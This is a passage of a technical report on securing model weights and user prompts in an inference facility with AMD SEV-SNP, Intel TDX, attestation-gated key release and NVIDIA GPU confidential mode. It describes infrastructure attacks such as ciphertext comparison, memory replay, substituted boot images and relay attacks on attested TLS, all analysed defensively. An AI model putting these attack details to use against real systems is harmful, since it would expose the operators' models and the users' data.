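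On the Intel server, the administrator can't edit the secure page tables and has to ask the TDX module to add host page 901. The module returns an error because guest page 5 is already in use. The administrator can ask it to remove the old page and then add the new one, but the new page stays pending, and the VM can't use it, until the VM's software accepts it. Correctly written software would refuse, and software that accepted the page by mistake would find zeros there instead of the administrator's text.

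#### Snapshots and migration

An administrator might try to get around these checks by saving the VM to disk or moving it to another server. When an AMD server moves a private page to disk, the security processor creates an authentication tag and records where the page belongs. When the page returns, the security processor checks that its contents haven't changed and puts it back in the same place.

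AMD uses a migration agent, which is itself a confidential VM, to move a whole VM to another server. The agent decides which servers may receive the VM and checks the receiving server's agent before sending anything. TDX similarly uses special confidential VMs on the two servers to exchange the keys for the transfer.

The owner has to trust the migration agent. AMD allows the agent to store a paused VM and restore it later, so an administrator could use an agent with weak rules to return the VM to an earlier state. The example facility may not need migration, since it runs the same model on all 125 servers and can restart the service elsewhere. In that case, the owner can avoid having to trust the agent by leaving it out.

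### The same data gives the same ciphertext

Both vendors use deterministic memory encryption. With a given key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel uses a standard method called AES-XTS, which encrypts 16 bytes at a time:

C = AES(K, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here P is the original data, C is the ciphertext and K is the VM's key. The hardware derives T from the address with a second key, and ⊕ is exclusive-or, which combines two strings of bits. At a given address, C changes from one write to the next only if P does.

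Suppose that a program in the VM uses a 16-byte block to record whether it has approved or refused the latest request. An administrator who could watch the ciphertext might see this (the values are invented and shortened):

| Time | Data in the VM | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | refused | 9C41... |
| 10:01 | approved | 5BE7... |
| 10:02 | refused | 9C41... |

Even without the key, the administrator can tell that the result at 10:02 was the same as at 10:00. If the administrator sent the 10:00 request and received a refusal, they also know that 9C41 means a refusal. From then on, they can read this block by comparing it with two known values.

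The list would not work at any other address in memory, because T would be different there. It is also useless for hard-to-predict data such as a random 128-bit key, which has 2^128 possible values, so an attacker would almost never see the same one twice. The method works against small, predictable values that a program writes repeatedly to the same address.

An attacker has to see the ciphertext more than once. On an AMD server without ciphertext hiding, the administrator can read it repeatedly with software on the host. Ciphertext hiding and TDX both block these reads, but an attacker who connects an interposer to the memory could still observe the ciphertext.

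Software can make the ciphertext vary by adding random data to each block. Intel warns that the program has to use new random data every time it writes. The random data also takes up memory. The method may be practical for a few sensitive values, but hardly for everything an inference program stores.

### Why old data can look valid

Freshness is the assurance that data read from memory is the latest version written. Suppose the VM keeps a list of users who may send prompts, and the owner removes someone from it. If an attacker could restore the list's old ciphertext at the same address, the VM would decrypt it correctly and accept that person's prompts again.

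SEV-SNP and TDX prevent an administrator from using ordinary host software to write old data back into a virtual machine's memory. On an AMD server, the reverse map table blocks the write. On an Intel server, the hardware either drops the write or detects the wrong ownership bit afterwards. These protections control who can write, but they do not give the data a version number, so nothing in the data shows that it is old.

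The MAC in Intel's cryptographic mode doesn't stop a physical attacker from replaying old data. If the attacker records an encrypted cache line with its MAC and ownership bit, then restores all of them at the same address, the old MAC still matches the old data. Intel says its two integrity modes protect against replay by software but not by a physical attacker. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP excludes attacks on the memory connection of a running server.

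The processor could detect old data by keeping a counter for each cache line and increasing it with every write. It would also have to protect the counters, or an attacker could restore an old counter along with the old data. The usual solution is a tree of counters in which each level protects the level below, and the processor keeps the top on the chip.

Neither vendor explains in its paper why it left this out, but the overhead for large memories is a likely reason. If each 64-byte cache line had an 8-byte counter, and each group of eight counters had another counter above it, 1 terabyte of memory would need 125 gigabytes for the first level and about another 18 for the levels above. The counters would form a tree 12 levels high. The processor could keep recently used counters on the chip, but some memory accesses would still require several more to check the counters.

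The first version of Intel SGX did use such a tree, typically for a protected area of 128 megabytes. The same calculation gives seven levels and about 18 megabytes of counters. Intel's 2026 paper shows that SGX also lacks protection against physical replay when it uses the newer memory encryption, which supports much larger memories. This fits the explanation that Intel gave up freshness to protect more memory.

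Counters could also have prevented repeated ciphertext. If the encryption included a counter that changed with every write, the same data would produce different ciphertext each time. Both vendors left counters out, which reduced the overhead of memory encryption, and accepted both weaknesses.

### What neither design promises

#### Availability

The host's hypervisor can still interrupt or end a confidential VM, or never run it, just as it can with an ordinary VM, and the VM can't prevent this. AMD allows this deliberately, because a server's operator needs to be able to regain control from a faulty or malicious VM.

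The hypervisor has the same power under TDX. On some Intel platforms, a single stray write can also end a VM, as in the overwriting example, and some memory errors can disable TDX on the whole server. In the example facility, losing one of the 125 servers removes 0.8% of the service's capacity. An administrator with root on all of them could stop the service.

#### Hidden access patterns

Encryption hides the contents of memory, but an administrator may still be able to see which parts a VM uses and when. This can reveal data. For example, if a program looks up each word of a prompt in a table, the location it reads depends on the word.

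AMD says that SEV-SNP does not prevent attacks that track a VM's use of pages or of the processor's caches, the small stores of recently used data. It also does not stop the host from using performance counters to identify the program a VM is running. AMD considers this less serious than exposing the data, since the program's identity is usually less sensitive. That is reasonable for the example owner, whose administrators probably know which inference program the servers run. It is less reassuring if what the host observes depends on a user's prompt.

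Intel has added a defence against administrators who interrupt a VM after every instruction to observe it in detail. If an interruption comes suspiciously soon after the VM resumes, the TDX module lets the VM run a small random number of further instructions before handing control to the hypervisor. It also looks for repeated page faults on the same instruction. These measures make observation harder, but don't hide all access patterns. Intel says one of its protections against misuse of memory addresses can help an attacker track accesses more precisely, down to a single cache line.

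AMD and Intel both leave part of the solution to software developers. AMD advises them to write sensitive code, such as encryption libraries, so that its memory accesses do not depend on secret values. An owner can choose an encryption library written this way, but rewriting a whole inference program would be much harder.

#### Safety from bugs in the guest

AMD treats everything inside the confidential VM as trusted, so the hardware does not protect against flaws in the inference program. For example, it would not stop the program from mistakenly writing prompts to a page shared with the host.

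Moving an operating system from an ordinary virtual machine to a confidential one can also expose flaws that did not matter before. Operating systems normally rely on the hypervisor for correct information about the processor. AMD gives the example of a hypervisor that understates how much memory the guest needs to save its registers, which could cause the guest to write past the end of the space it set aside. With SEV-SNP, the security processor can check this information, but the check is optional.

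Intel tells developers to treat any use of shared memory as communication with a potential attacker. The example owner therefore has to check every part of the VM's software that receives data from the host, including the disk and network drivers.

### SEV-SNP and TDX compared

AMD introduced SEV-SNP with its third-generation EPYC processors in March 2021. Intel introduced TDX with its fourth-generation Xeon Scalable processors, but at first offered it only through selected cloud providers. An owner who buys Intel servers should therefore look for the fifth generation or later. Support can vary by model and depends on the server's firmware, so the owner should confirm it with the supplier.

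| | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted components | AMD's processor hardware, security processor and firmware; all software in the VM; the migration agent, if used | Intel's processor hardware and firmware; the TDX module and its loader; all software in the VM; the migration VM, if used |
| Key handling | One memory key per VM, in hardware registers that software cannot read | One memory key per VM, in the encryption engines; the hypervisor assigns its number but cannot read or use it |
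| Control of page mapping | The hypervisor edits its page tables; the processor checks the result against the reverse map table | Only the TDX module edits the secure page tables, at the hypervisor's request |
| Integrity against host software | Page ownership checks and validation by the VM | Ownership bits and acceptance by the VM; some platforms can add a 28-bit MAC |
| What the host reads from a private page | Ciphertext, or a fixed value with ciphertext hiding | Zeros or another fixed pattern |
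| Freshness against a physical attacker | No | No |
| Availability against the host | No | No |
| Supported server processors, late 2026 | Third-generation EPYC (7003 series) and later; ciphertext hiding from the fifth generation | Fourth-generation Xeon Scalable through selected cloud providers; more widely from the fifth generation |

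## How does attestation decide who gets the key to the model?

The host administrator still chooses which software image a confidential VM starts from, and the hardware protects an altered program just as well as the real one. The owner therefore has to keep the key to the weights outside the VM and release it only after attestation confirms that the VM started with an approved program.

### What an attestation report contains

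According to ANSSI, an attestation report gives the software measurement, the firmware version, and the processor's model and unique identifier, and shows whether the confidential computing features are on.

Software inside the VM can add 64 bytes, called the report data, to the attestation report. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) points out that AMD's firmware copies these bytes into the signed report without interpreting them. The VM can use them to attach a public key to the report. The signature then proves that software in this VM supplied the key, but not that it generated the key well. For example, some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while reporting success. A VM that relied on those numbers could attach a guessable key to a genuine report.

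A chain of certificates links the key that signs the report to the manufacturer:

| | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| What signs the report | The AMD Secure Processor, with a key derived from the chip's own secrets and its firmware version | The Quoting Enclave, a small Intel program in SGX-protected memory, with its own attestation key |
| What certifies the signing key | An intermediate AMD key | A key specific to the processor, for which Intel issues a certificate |
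| Top of the chain | AMD's root key | Intel's root key |

The verifier already has the manufacturer's root certificate and uses it to check the chain of signatures down to the report. A valid chain shows that a genuine processor signed the report, as long as nobody has stolen a signing key. ANSSI warns that this check is useless unless the verifier also checks the software measurement, because a genuine processor can run a malicious program.

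### Key release in the example facility

In their reference design for key release, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attestation using a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records measurements of the software a computer starts. The same steps work with an SEV-SNP or TDX report.

Before the service starts, the owner encrypts the weights with a data key. The key service then encrypts, or wraps, the data key with another key that stays inside the service. The encrypted weights and the wrapped data key can go into ordinary storage. AES-GCM, a common encryption method, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so the example owner would have to encrypt its 1-terabyte model in at least 15 pieces.

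The owner also calculates the approved image's measurement and enters it in the key service's release policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted weights at this point.

A server then obtains the key as follows:

1. The host administrator starts a confidential VM from the approved image. AMD's security processor or Intel's TDX module measures the image.
2. The inference program in the VM generates a one-time pair of public and private keys. It connects to the key service using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic.
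3. The key service sends a fresh random number as a challenge.
4. The program hashes the challenge together with its one-time public key and requests an attestation report with this hash in the report data. It sends the report, the public key and the wrapped data key to the key service.
5. The key service checks the report's signature and certificates and recomputes the hash. It then compares the measurement with its policy and confirms that debug mode is off and the firmware is recent enough.
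6. If every check passes, the key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the one-time public key and sends it back.
7. The program recovers the data key with its one-time private key and decrypts the weights inside the confidential VM.

A full deployment also has to check the GPUs before the program copies any weights to them.

If a host administrator starts an altered image, its measurement differs and the key service refuses the request. Editing the measurement in the report invalidates the signature, and substituting a different public key changes the hash. The administrator can record the reply in step 6 but can't decrypt it without the private key inside the VM.

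Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not include the random challenge in their steps. Even without it, a copied report is of little use to someone who lacks the matching private key. The challenge helps if that private key leaks later, because it stops a thief from using that key with the old report to request the data key again.

They also recommend logging each time the key service decrypts the key to the model's weights. If the owner restarts all 125 servers once, the log should record 125 decryptions, and someone should investigate a 126th.

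### Code that loads after the measurement

The processor measures only the memory pages that the VM starts with. ANSSI notes that more pages can be added later, and that the report does not reflect their contents. This matters because the initial pages may hold little more than the VM's firmware. The firmware then loads the operating system's kernel from a disk, and the kernel loads the inference program.

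If the firmware runs whatever is on the disk, a host administrator can replace the inference program without changing the firmware. The report would still show the approved measurement, and the key service would release the key to the replacement program.

A measured boot chain extends the checks from the VM's initial pages to the inference program. The firmware uses a certificate in the initial pages to check the kernel's signature before running the kernel. Each stage then checks the next in the same way, and can also record a measurement of it in a log for the key service to check. TDX gives each VM four extra registers for these measurements. On SEV-SNP, the owner can record them in a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), implemented in software and run at privilege level 0 inside the VM.

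The chain also has to cover settings, because on Linux, changing one boot parameter can open a root command line instead of the normal start-up program. ANSSI therefore wants the firmware to measure the kernel, the temporary file system used during start-up and the boot parameters. The kernel should then measure the main file system.

Such chains are easy to get wrong. Edgeless Systems makes Contrast, a product for running containers (packaged applications) in confidential VMs. In August 2026, it published a critical security advisory titled "Generated policies don't detect all image substitutions".

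### Is the full check easier on the owner's own servers?

ANSSI's claim that the full check is currently possible only on physical servers the customer controls rests on a list of obstacles in cloud services. They help to show how much of this advantage the example owner would have:

| Part of the chain | Obstacle in cloud services | Position on the owner's servers |
|---|---|---|
| VM firmware | Providers often do not release the code for review, or do not let customers add a certificate for the next stage | The owner can build open-source firmware with its own certificate |
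| Boot loader and kernel | Customers cannot always sign them with their own certificate | The owner can sign both |
| Virtual TPM | Customers cannot review its code, and some providers run it beside the hypervisor, outside the VM | The owner can run its own inside the VM |
| Inference program | Checks usually stop once the kernel has started | The gap remains until the owner's engineers extend the chain |

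Extending the checks to the inference program takes engineering work in either setting.

The evidence for the claim is limited. ANSSI does not give results for individual cloud providers and says the details vary between them. Its paper is a year old, so some services may have improved. For physical servers, it cites one research paper, *Trustworthy Confidential Virtual Machines for the Masses* (Galanou and colleagues, 2023). That paper is enough to show that the full check is feasible in-house, but not that an owner can buy it ready-made.

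Pattern Labs and Anthropic give some indirect support for this. They say the cloud provider has to guarantee that its hardware measures the software correctly and that nobody has leaked the signing key. The owner in the example still depends on AMD or Intel for these guarantees, but not on a cloud provider.

The advantage also depends on who builds the VM's firmware. If the host administrators supply it, they have the same power over the chain as a cloud provider does. So the people who build and sign the inference image should also build the firmware, and the key service should accept only their version.

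### How far can the owner trust the approved image?

A complete boot chain shows that the VM started the software the image signer approved. It does not protect the weights if the signer approved a program that leaks them.

#### Reproducible builds

Suppose reviewers approve harmless source code, but the image signer compiles a different version that copies out the weights. The measurement in the policy would match the malicious image.

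A reproducible build turns the same source code into an identical image every time. Two teams can therefore build the image on separate machines, and the owner adds its measurement to the policy only if the results match. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the final image. Where this is impractical, they suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source code, although this takes more judgement than comparing two hashes.

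The comparison can catch a dishonest signer or a compromised build machine, but not malicious code that was already in the source, because both images would contain it. The same is true of a malicious compiler or library that both teams downloaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk which showed that some build tools for Intel SGX came from the manufacturer's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered them on the way.

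The owner therefore also needs a second person to review each change to the source code, and a fixed set of vetted tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs. For AI inference, those libraries still include large components such as the deep-learning framework, which few owners could review line by line.

They also recommend a general loading program that contains no part of the model, so that the owner can use the same image for several models and rarely has to change it. That would make a careful review more practical, though the owner loses this benefit if serving engineers want a new version every week.

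#### Vulnerable software and old images

Honest reviewers can approve a program with a serious bug. A specially written prompt might exploit a flaw in the code that reads it and give a user control of the program. The host can attack too, because the VM's traffic passes through it. For example, it could impersonate the server that looks up network addresses and send a malformed reply.

If the release policy still includes the measurement of an old image with a known bug, a host administrator can start that image, obtain the key and exploit the bug, even after a new image fixes it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

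The owner has to remove the old measurement once the new image is in use. During a gradual update of 125 servers in the example facility, the policy would have to accept both images. If the old image has a serious flaw, the owner may prefer to remove its measurement immediately. Servers that already hold the key would keep running, but any server that restarted would need the new image.

#### Prompts in the logs

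An approved program can also leak data through ordinary features. A serving engineer might turn on logging of full prompts to investigate a fault and forget to turn it off. If the log goes to the host's disk, the host administrator can read it. The attestation report would still be correct, because the owner approved the program.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the program should do nothing with the weights or users' data beyond what inference requires. Reviewers should therefore check everything that leaves the VM, including logs, error reports and performance data. The approved image should also have no remote login for engineers, who could otherwise read prompts from inside the VM.

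### Who can change the release policy?

The key service releases the key to any image that its policy permits, so a person who can edit the policy can get the model. A rogue key-release administrator could add to the policy the measurement of a malicious image, or a rule that allows decryption without attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a model owner's cloud administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, gives the account permission to use the decryption key, and decrypts the weights without attacking the confidential VM.

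One remedy is to require two people to approve each policy change. Suppose the example facility has four key-release administrators, each with Nevo's assumed 2% chance of being untrustworthy. If any one can edit the policy alone, the chance that at least one could abuse it is 1 − 0.98^4, or about 8%. The chance that at least two are untrustworthy is about 0.2%.

The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the calculation assumes that the four are independent and that an honest administrator never approves a colleague's bad request. The key service also has to enforce the rule. An administrator with root on the machine that runs it may be able to bypass the approval screen and change the policy or read the key directly.

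#### Three places for the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. They wrote mainly with cloud providers in mind, but each has an equivalent in the example facility:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness | Equivalent in the example facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | It may already support attestation | The provider, or anyone who takes over the owner's account, can edit the policy | A key service run by the host administrators |
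| A separate machine that belongs to the model owner | The cloud provider cannot edit the policy | The owner must build the service, secure the connection and check reports correctly | A key service run by a separate team with separate accounts |
| Inside the confidential VM | The key never leaves the TEE | It is hard to keep the key when the VM restarts | A key service that runs alongside the inference program |

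If the host administrators run the key service, they can approve their own altered image, so attestation gives the owner almost no protection from them.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a separate machine eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. This is true if the attacker controls only the cloud account, but the separate machine has administrators too. A hardware security module could stop them from copying the key, but in October 2025, ANSSI knew of none that could check a confidential VM's report itself. The owner would have to put a checking program in front of the module, and whoever controlled that program could make the module release a key.

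Of these options, only running the key service inside the confidential VM meets RAND's condition for SL4 that the key originate inside the TEE and stay there. A confidential VM may have no safe place to store the key when it shuts down, so one copy of the service might have to run permanently and keep the key in encrypted memory. In the example facility, a power cut that stopped every copy of the service would destroy the key. The owner would then have to encrypt the weights again from another copy of the weights, which someone could steal.

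For most owners, a separate machine is the most practical choice, as long as the host administrators have no accounts on it and two people approve each policy change. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline until a server needs the key, which gives an attacker less time to misuse the service. The 125 running servers already have the weights and would not need the service, but none could restart while it was offline. ANSSI warns that a separate key service can cause an outage in this way.

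### Can an attacker divert the connection?

Attestation has to identify the machine at the other end of a connection as well as the software it runs. Attested TLS combines a TLS connection with an attestation report. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, and his co-authors found two attacks on it, diversion and relay. Some press coverage, including SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, conflated the two.

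#### Diversion

A website normally sends a certificate that links its name to a public key. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examined two designs that send an attestation report instead, including Intel's RA-TLS. The report shows that approved software is running on a genuine processor, but not which server the client has reached.

An attacker can exploit this by redirecting the client to another server running the same approved software. This is dangerous if the attacker has physically tampered with that server and can read what it receives. In 2025, ANSSI named RA-TLS as an example of the open protocols suppliers should adopt. An owner that followed this advice would still need to check the server's identity separately.

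#### Relay

The relay attack works even if the client asks for the right server. The attacker must first extract the private key that the confidential VM uses for TLS. When a user connects, the attacker's machine answers and opens its own connection to the VM to obtain a genuine attestation report. It passes this report to the user and uses the stolen key to complete the TLS handshake that sets up the user's connection. All the user's checks succeed, but the prompts go to the attacker's machine.

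Sardar and colleagues tested seven ways to tie the report to the connection during the handshake. Four used a single value: one of two random numbers from the client, a value derived early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combined these values. They modelled each method in ProVerif, a program that searches security protocols for attacks, and found a relay attack on all seven.

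They argue that the report needs to include something derived from a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the user and another to the VM, each with different secrets, so a report made for one would not match the other. They recommend sending the report after the handshake, when the final secrets exist.

A paper on a defence called *TEE Anchor* (2026) is less critical of existing designs. It describes attested TLS as robust if the report includes session-specific data, such as the server's certificate, but weak if it includes only a random number. The paper disagrees with Sardar's team mostly about whether an attacker can get the VM's private key. The team's model allows for this, but under *TEE Anchor*'s assumptions it requires a physical attack.

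#### Which products are affected?

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the relay weakness as CVE-2026-33697. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* names only Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both SEV-SNP and TDX. No patch was available when the entry was published in March 2026. The entry confirms that an attacker must first extract the private key through physical access, a side channel or an attack on how the processor runs instructions ahead of time.

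Cocos AI has since redesigned its protocol. Its developers, Oina and Miladinovic, say in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that the new version ties the report to the key that encrypts the handshake, which Sardar's team calls level 2. Level 3 ties the report to the key that encrypts the data sent afterwards, and the team doubts that attestation during the handshake can achieve this on its own.

In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed that its software could accept an SEV-SNP report with empty or missing report data, which would defeat any method of tying the report to the connection. An owner should test whether its key service rejects such reports.

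Sardar and colleagues also list products from Edgeless Systems, Privasys and Meta. Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake in September 2026. In the researchers' analysis that month, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system were still vulnerable.

The CVE has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The researchers compare this with the lower scores of several attacks on AMD and Intel hardware and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. This comparison exaggerates the danger because an attacker may need one of those lower-scored attacks to extract the private key. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the flaw is in a particular protocol design, not in the hardware or attestation as a whole. Anjuna sells confidential computing software and has an interest in making this argument, but the conclusion fits the evidence from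 testing models of the protocols with ProVerif.

#### Work on a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has a working group, SEAT, on combining attestation with TLS. In slides for an April symposium, Sardar (2026) calls it the first IETF group whose charter includes formal analysis, which means checking protocol designs mathematically.

The group has not settled the dispute. One vulnerable proposal was withdrawn in July 2026. A successor keeps attestation during the handshake and adds another round afterwards. Sardar and colleagues accept that the later round may prevent relay attacks, but argue that it makes the earlier one unnecessary. Their document is also a draft, and they are a party to the dispute.

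*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes TLSLatch, a system for protecting existing programs without changing them. TLSLatch checks that the server's current connection key came from inside the protected VM and holds back sensitive traffic until the check succeeds. The evaluation used processors from the Chinese manufacturer Hygon, so it does not show how well TLSLatch works with SEV-SNP or TDX.

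#### When the owner controls both ends

In the example facility, the owner runs both the confidential VMs and the key service. A relay attack on the connection between them would add little risk. The key service encrypts the data key with the one-time public key in the attestation report, so an attacker who diverts the reply also needs the matching private key to read it. An attacker who can extract that private key from the VM may be able to extract the data key directly.

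Users' prompts are more exposed if only TLS protects them. An attacker who stole the VM's TLS key could impersonate the VM and collect prompts for as long as the VM used that key. The owner can reduce this risk by changing the key often and attesting each connection after the handshake.

The owner can also limit diversion by recording the processor identifiers of its 125 servers on delivery. The key service and the users' software would then reject a report from any other machine. In *TEE Anchor*, an organisation similarly vouches for its own machines. The paper treats diversion as a threat only if the connection goes to a machine that someone can attack physically.

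A rogue hardware technician may be able to do that inside the facility. Sardar (2025) distinguishes diversion to another data centre from diversion within the same one. A list of approved processors prevents diversion to another data centre, but not to a tampered server whose processor is on the list. Since all 125 servers do the same job, users' software would normally accept any of them.

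## How is the model protected once it is on the GPU?

After the key service releases the key, the inference program decrypts the weights inside the confidential VM and copies them to the GPUs. SEV-SNP and TDX protect the main processor's memory, but a GPU needs its own protection because it is a separate device with its own memory, firmware and debugging connections.

NVIDIA first released a confidential mode for its GPUs in 2023, starting with the Hopper generation (H100 and H200). The later Blackwell (including the B200 and B300) and Rubin generations have it too. The mode also needs a confidential VM on the main processor.

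Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which only the GPU can decrypt the model, and the main processor just passes encrypted data along. NVIDIA's design has two TEEs, one on the main processor and one on the GPU. There, software in the confidential VM handles unencrypted weights and prompts before sending them to the GPU, so an administrator who breaks SEV-SNP or TDX can read them even if the GPU's protections hold.

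### How the VM checks the GPU

NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the GPU never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host. When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and nobody can change that firmware until the next reset.

One server in the example facility would start as follows:

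1. The host administrator turns on confidential mode, resets the GPUs and assigns them to the confidential VM.
2. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the VM, opens a session with each GPU using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating hardware. A Diffie-Hellman exchange lets both ends compute the same secret key without sending it. The host carries the messages but can't learn the key.
3. Each GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings. A verifier compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values for approved firmware.
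4. If the check succeeds, software in the VM marks the GPUs as ready and the driver starts accepting work.

NVIDIA runs an online verifier, which checks the GPU's report together with the SEV-SNP or TDX measurements. NVIDIA also supplies a local verifier, which may suit a facility that restricts outside connections.

The ready setting is a weak safeguard. Users can turn it on manually, and it is already on in a special mode for developers (NVIDIA, 2025). The owner's key service should therefore do its own check of the GPU reports before it releases the model key. It should also send one fresh challenge that both the processor and GPU reports must include, so an administrator can't reuse an old GPU report. These checks assume nobody has stolen a signing key.

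### Crossing the PCIe bus

A confidential VM blocks devices from accessing its private memory pages, so the driver and the GPU exchange data through a staging buffer in shared pages that the host can read. NVIDIA calls this a bounce buffer.

To send part of the model, the driver encrypts it with the session key and puts it in the buffer. The GPU's copy engine fetches the data, decrypts it and writes it to protected GPU memory. Answers return the same way. In the example, each GPU receives its 125 gigabytes of weights through the buffer when the service starts. After that, the buffer mostly carries prompts, answers and instructions.

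*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how AES-GCM encryption protects messages from a hostile host. AES-GCM combines the key with a 96-bit number that changes for every message, so two identical prompts produce different ciphertext. Each message also carries a tag that depends on the key and the contents. If the host changes the message, the tag no longer matches and the GPU rejects the message.

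The VM and the GPU each keep their own count of messages. If the host records a message and sends it again later, the GPU tries to decrypt it with the current count and the check fails. This protects data crossing the PCIe bus against replay, which SEV-SNP and TDX do not do for main memory. The host can still see when data crosses and roughly how much, which may reveal the length of a prompt.

NVIDIA's software can replace the session key, but the August 2025 release could not do this in Hopper's eight-GPU mode or on Blackwell. NVIDIA warned that in the Hopper mode, an attacker with superuser access could collect ciphertext and try to break the encryption. It advised users to restart the VM to get new keys. Restarting also prevents crashes that occur when a program uses up the numbers available for its messages.

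### What the host can no longer reach

In confidential mode, the GPU keeps the unencrypted weights and prompts in a protected region of its memory. A hardware firewall blocks the host from this region and from most of the registers that control the GPU. On Hopper, a second firewall blocks access by other GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

On an ordinary server, an administrator with driver-level access could copy out GPU memory, as in the TunnelS attack. In confidential mode, the driver runs inside the VM, and NVIDIA tells operators not to install one on the host. An administrator who installed one anyway would still have to get past the firewall to read GPU memory.

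The mode also restricts maintenance access to the GPU. The baseboard management controller gets only basic information about the GPU's health. The GPU disables JTAG, a hardware debugging interface, and turns off the performance counters that could reveal what a program is doing. Developer mode turns the counters back on, but a GPU in developer mode fails attestation.

A host administrator can turn off the GPU's confidential mode, but this requires a reset, which destroys the session keys. The GPU would then fail the next attestation.

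### Encrypted or only access-controlled?

Access control blocks the normal ways of reading data but leaves the data itself readable. Encryption also protects it from someone who taps the connection or the memory chip. NVIDIA uses both, in different places:

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Access-controlled | Encrypted on the RTX PRO 6000; NVIDIA makes no such claim for the B200 or B300 | Protected, but NVIDIA does not specify how |
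| PCIe traffic | Encrypted, through the staging buffer | Encrypted, through the staging buffer | NVIDIA includes the rack's interconnects but gives no details for PCIe |
| NVLink traffic | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted on the B200 and B300 | Inside the protected domain |
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs |

The GPUs probably protect their memory differently because of where the memory chips are. On Hopper and the B200, the memory is in the same package as the GPU, which makes it hard to tap. The RTX PRO 6000 uses separate memory chips on the circuit board, and the GPU encrypts everything it sends to them.

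In a typical GPU server, the processor's main memory is in separate modules and is easier to reach than the GPU's memory. *Running AI Agents Inside TEEs Without Losing Your Mind* (Mishra, 2026) describes the opposite, with processor memory inside the chip package and GPU memory out on the PCIe bus.

#### Hopper's unencrypted links

The example model is spread over eight GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink. Those results depend on users' prompts. Hopper's eight-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, doesn't encrypt this traffic because NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

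Mishra lists Hopper's NVLink as unprotected. Its traffic is unencrypted, but the mode restricts access by requiring the host to assign all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them to a single confidential VM. Attestation also covers the switches. Host software therefore shouldn't be able to read the traffic, but someone who could physically tap the links might.

#### Blackwell's change during 2026

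Blackwell has dedicated hardware to encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. NVIDIA's documents from August 2025 were inconsistent about whether this was supported. Nertney and Mandakolathur described support for eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential VM, while the release notes from the same month listed support for only one. The release notes are the better guide to what customers could use. Under that limit, an owner whose model needed eight GPUs could not run it in one confidential VM.

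A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later reported that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590. By July 2026, NVIDIA listed this as a feature of both the B200 and the B300, and had run tests on a B300 server with TDX. An owner buying Blackwell servers in late 2026 can therefore expect encrypted NVLink if the software is recent enough.

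#### Rubin's protected rack

The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera processors. NVIDIA describes the rack as one security domain covering the GPUs, processors and interconnects. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus. NVIDIA's product page is less specific, so an owner who needs encryption on a particular connection should ask for the technical documentation.

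NVIDIA says the platform's chips are in full production. The rack uses NVIDIA's Vera processors, so neither SEV-SNP nor TDX protects it. An owner would have to assess the security of those processors separately.

### Can the GPU use the VM's memory directly?

Copying everything through a staging buffer takes time. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential VM accept a device as part of its TEE. The VM first checks the device's identity and locked settings. If it accepts them, the device can read and write the VM's private memory directly. A companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), encrypts the PCIe traffic in hardware.

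The processor and the GPU both have to support TDISP. Intel's version for its processors is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU has to let the encrypted traffic through.

Direct access also requires the VM to trust the GPU more, because with TDISP a compromised GPU could reach the VM's private memory. A staging buffer limits it to the VM's shared pages.

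In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur presented direct access as a future alternative for the B100 and B200. That month's release notes list only modes that use a staging buffer. NVIDIA's July 2026 article on performance still lists reduced bandwidth between processor and GPU as a drawback of confidential mode, and does not mention TDISP. Direct access needs support in the processor, GPU, firmware and driver, and none of these documents shows that an owner can buy a fully supported combination in late 2026. The owner should plan for the staging buffer unless a supplier can demonstrate direct access on the exact configuration it is selling.

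### NVIDIA's design on one example server

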